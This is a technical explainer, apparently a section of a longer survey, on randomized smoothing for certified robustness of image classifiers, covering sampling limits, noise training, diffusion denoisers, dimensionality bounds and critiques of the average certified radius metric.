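The last step uses the two-class formula even when there are many classes. This is safe because the runner-up's probability cannot exceed $1-p_A$, but it can understate the robustness. With $p_A=0.4$ and $p_B=0.3$, the general formula certifies a radius of $0.14\sigma$, while the program abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up, so the understatement tends to be small.

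In the flat-boundary example, the classifier would label about 97,725 of 100,000 noisy copies correctly. The lower bound on the probability of the correct class would be about 0.976 at 99.9% confidence, giving a certified radius of about 0.49, slightly below the true 0.5. With 1,000 copies and the same proportion correct, the radius would be about 0.43.

The 99.9% confidence level accounts only for randomness in the noise samples, not for the attacker's choice of perturbation. If the lower bound is correct, the guarantee covers every perturbation inside the radius.

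Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all $n$ copies vote for the same class. If the true probability were $p$, a unanimous vote would occur with probability $p^n$, so values of $p$ for which $p^n$ is below $\alpha$ can be ruled out. The lower bound is therefore $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the largest possible certified radius is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

At 99.9% confidence this gives:

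| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

A network that predicts the same class everywhere has an infinite true radius, but its certified radius from 100,000 samples is at most $3.81\sigma$. (Cohen and colleagues say $4\sigma$ needs about 100,000 samples, but their formula requires about 218,000.) At $\sigma=0.5$ this limit is 1.91, which is why their ImageNet classifier with that noise level certified no test images at radius 2, although it certified 29% at radius 1.5.

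Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics processor, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image, and took 0.15 seconds with 100. With that many copies at $\sigma=0.25$, the program abstained on 12% of ImageNet test images, and on 1% with 10,000.

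An attacker can make the program abstain without leaving the certified radius. In the flat-boundary example, a perturbation of length 0.45 toward the boundary reduces the correct class's share of the vote to 58%. The ideal smoothed classifier is still right, but a program that draws 100 noisy copies would abstain about 96% of the time. With 1,000 copies, it would return the correct class about 96% of the time. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of their theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the leading class keeps a chosen margin.

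### Can sampling certify what it almost never finds?

Sutton and colleagues argue that random sampling may need exponentially many draws to find a single error, and they extend this objection to methods that certify robustness with noise.

Smoothing does not require finding such an error. The program estimates how often the base network chooses each class, and the proof converts that frequency into a distance. A run of 100,000 votes without a single error certifies the largest radius possible with that many votes. The confidence bound depends only on the number of votes and how they split, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of input coordinates.

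The exponential growth that Sutton and colleagues describe does appear when the desired radius is many times larger than $\sigma$. The number of samples needed to certify a radius of $k\sigma$ grows roughly as $e^{k^2/2}$. Certifying $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million unanimous votes, and certifying $6\sigma$ takes about 7 billion.

Their theorem fixes the length of the noise vector, so $\sigma$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. A fixed radius therefore becomes a larger multiple of $\sigma$ as $d$ grows, and the required number of samples grows exponentially with $d$. On CIFAR-10, noise vectors of length 1 correspond to $\sigma=0.018$, so 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.069. Smoothing avoids this by fixing $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.25$, the same votes certify a radius of 0.95, but the noise vectors have a length of about 14.

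The objection still holds for the base network. In the example with the ball of errors, 100,000 noisy copies at $\sigma=0.1$ would all receive the right class, and the program would certify a radius of 0.38, even though the base network is wrong at points little more than 0.1 away. If an engineer certified the vote but deployed the base network without noise to save computing time, the certificate would not apply.

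A useful certificate therefore requires a base network that classifies inputs correctly under noise with a much larger norm than the perturbations it must resist. Ordinary networks rarely do this, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that smoothing in practice needs a base network trained for noise or robustness, typically by adding noise to the training inputs.

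## What does noise training add to randomized smoothing, and where does the guarantee run out?

Randomized smoothing needs a base network that classifies most noisy copies of an input correctly, and training with the same σ used for smoothing provides one. Since 2019, better training methods and image denoisers have raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 74%. But the certified radius is only a few σ, while the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so certifying a larger radius requires much more noise, which lowers accuracy. If the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate separately, the certifiable limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ unless σ grows.

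### Why the base network needs noise training

In high dimensions, almost none of the noisy copies lie close to the original image. Cohen and colleagues point out that clean and moderately noisy photographs therefore form practically separate sets, so a network trained only on clean photographs may not classify noisy ones correctly. The smoothing theorem still holds for such a network, but the class that wins the vote is often wrong.

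In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how noise training changes certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 4% for a ResNet50 trained on clean images and 52% for one trained with noise. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 3% and 45%. Without noise training, the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier was right about 10% of the time even with no attacker, no better than guessing among ten classes.

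Noise training suits this purpose because it minimizes a quantity that controls the vote. Let $p_t(x+\varepsilon)$ be the probability that the network gives to the right class on a noisy copy. Since the negative logarithm is convex,

$$-\log\mathbb{E}\,p_t(x+\varepsilon)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_t(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

Cohen and colleagues justify noise training with this inequality. The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average loss that noise training minimizes.

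A short argument extends it to the certified radius. Whenever the network votes for a wrong class, the right class has a probability of at most ½, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$. If the average loss under noise at some input is $\bar L$, the error rate there is at most $\bar L/\ln2$, and for $\bar L$ below $\tfrac12\ln2$ the smoothed classifier is correct within a radius of at least

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\bar L}{\ln 2}\right).$$

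In the earlier example of an image 0.5 from a flat boundary, the average loss at $\sigma=0.1$ was 0.0003, which gives a certified radius of about 0.33. A low average loss therefore limits what the worst perturbation can do to the vote, but not what it can do to the base network.

The main weakness of noise training is that its effect on the decision boundary fades once the boundary is a few σ away. This matters less here, because randomized smoothing with 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ.

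The training noise should match the noise added at prediction, when the smoothed classifier takes its vote. When Cohen and colleagues fixed the prediction noise at $\sigma=0.5$ and trained base networks at other levels, certified accuracy fell. Too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

### Training for the vote

Plain noise training rewards good predictions on individual noisy copies. Two later methods work on the averaged prediction directly.

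In 2019, Salman and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training in a method called SmoothAdv. For each training image, SmoothAdv draws between one and eight noise vectors and averages the network's class probabilities over them. It then searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss of this average, adds the same noise vectors to the perturbed image, and updates the weights using the resulting noisy images. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably worse certificates, because it does not train the network on noisy inputs.

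Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, maximize the certified radius without running an attack. A count of votes changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. They replace each class's vote share with its average probability, for which the same radius formula holds. If $\bar p_t$ is the average probability of the right class and $\bar p_B$ that of the strongest competitor, the loss is

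$$-\log\bar p_t+\frac{\lambda\sigma}{2}\max\big(\gamma-\xi,\,0\big),\qquad \xi=\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_B).$$

The second term applies only to images that the averaged network already classifies correctly. It disappears once $\xi$ reaches the chosen cap $\gamma$. Without the cap, training could become unstable, because the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ grows without limit as a probability approaches 1.

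MACER and SmoothAdv need much more computation than plain noise training. For an ImageNet network at $\sigma=0.25$, Zhai and colleagues measured 54 hours for plain noise training, 118 for MACER and 193 for SmoothAdv. On CIFAR-10 the times were 1.3, 62 and 83 hours, in the same order.

### Denoising before classifying

The classifier does not have to be trained on noisy images if another network removes the noise first. Salman, Sun and colleagues placed a denoiser in front of a fixed classifier and smoothed the pair. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for the ResNet50 trained on clean images from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when they trained the denoiser without access to the classifier's weights. The denoiser only has to remove enough of the Gaussian noise for the vote to be correct, and does not have to remove the attacker's perturbation.

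Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Such models generate images and learn by removing Gaussian noise of many different strengths. During their training, they receive inputs of the form

$$\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. To match this form, the program multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt\alpha$, with $\alpha$ chosen so that $(1-\alpha)/\alpha=\sigma^2$ on the model's pixel scale. The model removes the noise in one step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

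The usual generation process adds fresh noise at each of its many steps. Carlini and colleagues found that it produced sharper images but sometimes added details that belonged to another class. A multi-step process without fresh noise did better than a single step, raising one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73% at $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10.

This approach moves the noise training from the classifier to the denoiser, which still has to be trained on the noise level it will be used on. With a denoiser trained only at $\sigma=0.25$, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 79% at that noise level but 16% at $\sigma=0.5$. Training the denoiser on the full range of noise levels raised these to 86% and 72%.

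The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, using the best of three noise levels at each radius. The first three rows come from Zhai and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 20 |
| MACER | 57 | 43 | 31 | 25 | 14 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

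The denoiser's lead at small radii comes partly from larger models and more data. Carlini and colleagues used a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, pretrained on extra images, while the other rows use a ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller classifier and no extra data, their method certified 55.7% at radius 0.5, slightly less than SmoothAdv's 57.6%. Fine-tuning that classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 63.8%. At radius 3, where the noise is strongest, the denoiser does worse than SmoothAdv. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser fills in content from the wrong class when the noise is this strong.

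Later research has focused on this problem. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier only on denoised images that it labels confidently, which excludes many whose content has changed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses systematic differences between denoised and clean images. Its single ImageNet classifier reached 79% accuracy without an attacker, and certified accuracies of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5. These certified accuracies are 3, 10 and 18 points above those of Carlini and colleagues, but at radius 2 the classifier's certified accuracy is zero.

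### A few σ against σ√d

At $\sigma=0.25$, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 97, which is 194 times the length of the perturbations in the first column of the table. On CIFAR-10 the ratio at the same radius is 28. The base network therefore has to classify images under noise much larger than the perturbations the guarantee covers. For a fixed $\sigma$ and radius, this ratio grows as $\sqrt d$, as does the gap between random and chosen perturbations.

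Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which hides more of the image and lowers accuracy. On unattacked ImageNet images, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was 67% accurate at $\sigma=0.25$, 57% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma=1$. With the diffusion denoiser, accuracy at the same noise levels was 83%, 77% and 60%.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains the loss geometrically. Smoothing shrinks class regions that are bounded or narrow. Suppose a base classifier assigns one class to a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and another class everywhere else. At any σ above about 0.018, most noisy copies of the ball's center land outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier gets even the center wrong. As σ increases, the certified radius inside such a region grows and then falls to zero, and its peak is lower in higher dimensions.

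However, a larger $d$ does not always hurt. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified radius. The base classifier first averages each 2×2 block of pixels in the larger image. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so noise of $2\sigma$ on the large image becomes noise of $\sigma$ on the small one. The votes stay the same, but the noise level in the radius formula doubles. A perturbation that changes every pixel by a fixed amount also doubles in length, so the protection per pixel stays the same.

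### Attackers with a limit on each coordinate

Many attacks may change every coordinate by up to $\eta$. The longest such perturbation has length $\eta\sqrt d$, so a Euclidean radius $R$ covers the attack only if $\eta<R/\sqrt d$. On ImageNet, $\eta=2/255$ requires a radius of 3.04, and the best method in the table certifies only 20% of images at radius 3. On CIFAR-10, $\eta=8/255$ requires a radius of 1.74, and SmoothAdv certifies 24% of test images at 1.75. The better of the single-step adversarial training methods described earlier kept 42% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but without a guarantee.

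Changing the noise distribution can bring only limited improvement, and a simple base classifier shows why. Suppose that the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with standard deviation σ, and that the certificate uses only the vote share $p_A$. The certificate must then be valid for every base classifier with that vote share, including one that compares the average of all $d$ coordinates with a threshold.

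Noise changes this average by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt d$, which is approximately Gaussian when $d$ is large. A vote share of $p_A$ therefore means that the threshold is about $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\,\sigma/\sqrt d$ away. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by $\eta$ shifts the average by $\eta$, so no such certificate can allow a limit much above

$$\eta_{\max}\approx\frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{\sqrt d}.$$

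Gaussian noise already achieves this value. At $\sigma=0.25$ with 100,000 unanimous votes, it is 0.0025 for ImageNet, or about 0.6 of a brightness step.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves a general version for the $p$-norm, $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which is the Euclidean length at $p=2$ and approaches the largest change to any single coordinate as $p$ grows. For $p>2$, the certifiable radius shrinks with the input dimension $d$ as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$, and no independent, identically distributed noise improves on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor.

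Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, do not assume independence. Let $r$ be the certified radius in the $p$-norm and $\Delta$ the gap between the scores of the top two classes. They prove that any noise distribution that gives this guarantee for all base classifiers must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\varepsilon_i^2\ \ge\ C\,d^{\,1-2/p}\,r^2\,\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}$$

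for 99% of the pixels, where $C$ is a constant. For a per-coordinate limit $\eta$, the typical noise on each pixel must therefore grow in proportion to $\eta\sqrt d$.

A smoothed classifier can stay accurate as image dimension grows, although Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually dominate the useful information in an image and make the classifier trivial. In the block-averaging construction, σ doubles whenever $\sqrt d$ doubles, as their theorem requires, but accuracy does not change because the noise overwhelms individual pixels and not the averages of many pixels. Their conclusion is more plausible if the added pixels carry new information that the classifier needs.

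The shape of the noise does matter for other attackers. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives the best shape for each type of limit when the vote is nearly tied. For a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, the best shape is a cube, meaning uniform noise on each coordinate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares noise types on CIFAR-10. With noise training and a total change of up to 3, uniform noise certified 29% of images, while Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise, certified at most 7%.

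Another response is to reduce the dimension before smoothing. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space and discards input directions that contribute little to the data's variation, so perturbations of any size along those directions have no effect. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and proves a Euclidean radius for the original input. The impossibility results do not apply directly, because they require a certificate that works for every base classifier, and these methods restrict the classifier. But average brightness is usually a major source of variation in photographs. If a projection keeps it, the projection does not shrink an attack that brightens every pixel.

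### The cost of sampling

Denoisers make certification slower because each vote requires running two networks. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 votes take about two minutes per image, compared with 15 seconds for the original method on an older graphics processor. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 votes, which lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.20σ.

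*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a network to predict the radius that sampling would give. At the two noise levels tested, the prediction was higher than the sampled radius for 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. Some of these higher radii may still be safe, since sampling gives a cautious estimate, but they are not proven to be.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* instead calculates the effect of the noise by treating the network as linear near each input. It reports certification almost ten times as fast and 76% certified accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test where uniform noise reached 29%. But a linear approximation alone does not give a lower bound on the true vote share, so a guarantee for the original network would also need a bound on the approximation error.

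The general formula can certify some images that the two-class formula cannot, without extra votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this helps most at large σ, where the votes spread over more classes.

### What the average certified radius rewards

Zhai and colleagues also introduced the average certified radius, a single score for comparing smoothed classifiers. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counting as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop using it.

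Their simplest objection is that a useless classifier can score well. Take two equally common classes and $\sigma=1$. One classifier always returns the same class, and another gives the right class 90% of the vote on every image. At 99.9% confidence, the average radii are:

| Votes per image | Always the same class | 90% of votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
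| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 votes, the constant classifier always wins. With 100,000, it scores about 1.9, while the other cannot exceed 1.28.

The metric also gives much more weight to easy images. Raising the vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.78. An image with a vote share below 0.5 contributes nothing, so improving it has no effect on the metric unless its share rises above 0.5.

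Sun and colleagues found this bias in the trained networks. Compared with plain noise training, newer methods left more CIFAR-10 images with a vote share near zero and more with a share near one. They then modified plain noise training to discard hard images, present easy ones more often and select more damaging noise for them. This gave the highest average certified radius yet on CIFAR-10.

From hundreds of SmoothAdv models, Zhai and colleagues chose the one with the largest average radius at each noise level. At $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the chosen model has an average radius of 0.709, compared with 0.491 for plain noise training, but it classifies only 50% of images correctly, compared with 65%. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is also lower, at 46% compared with 54%. At the same noise level, MACER has an average radius of 0.726 and 66% accuracy, so a large average radius does not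 always come from neglecting hard images.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the full distribution of vote shares. Reporting certified accuracy at fixed radii avoids the averaging problem, but a table that picks the best σ for each radius can also mislead. The diffusion-denoised classifier that certifies 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 certifies none at radius 1, and the one that can certify images at radius 3 certifies only 50% at radius 0.5.

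### Fitting the noise to the input

The best noise level σ varies between images, but choosing it separately for each one can break the guarantee. The smoothing theorem assumes that the votes at the original and perturbed inputs use the same σ, and an attacker who changes the input may also change σ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs a case in which tuning σ at each point produces an invalid certified radius above 50, because a point within that radius receives a smaller σ and a different class. Some earlier methods avoid such conflicts by storing a region around each test input and keeping the prediction fixed there, so their predictions depend on which inputs came before.

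Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ may vary between inputs as long as it is constant near the input in question. Suppose that σ does not change within a distance $R_\sigma$ of $x$, and that smoothing with this σ certifies a radius $R_c$. Every point closer than $R_\sigma$ uses the same noise, so the ordinary theorem applies there, and the prediction is constant within

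$$\min(R_\sigma,\,R_c).$$

To obtain $R_\sigma$, they use a second smoothed classifier whose classes are the allowed noise levels. For each training image, they estimate the certified radius at every level from 100 noisy copies and label the image with the level that gives the largest radius. At prediction time, the second classifier first votes on σ, and the main one then votes on the image's class. Each vote can fail with a small probability, and the chance of a wrong certificate is at most the sum of these two probabilities.

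Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than with earlier input-dependent methods, by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. Prediction took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The classifier that chooses σ still uses one fixed noise level, at least as high as the largest σ it can assign. It must choose reliably under that noise, because a narrow majority for the chosen σ limits the final radius even when the vote on the image's class is nearly unanimous.
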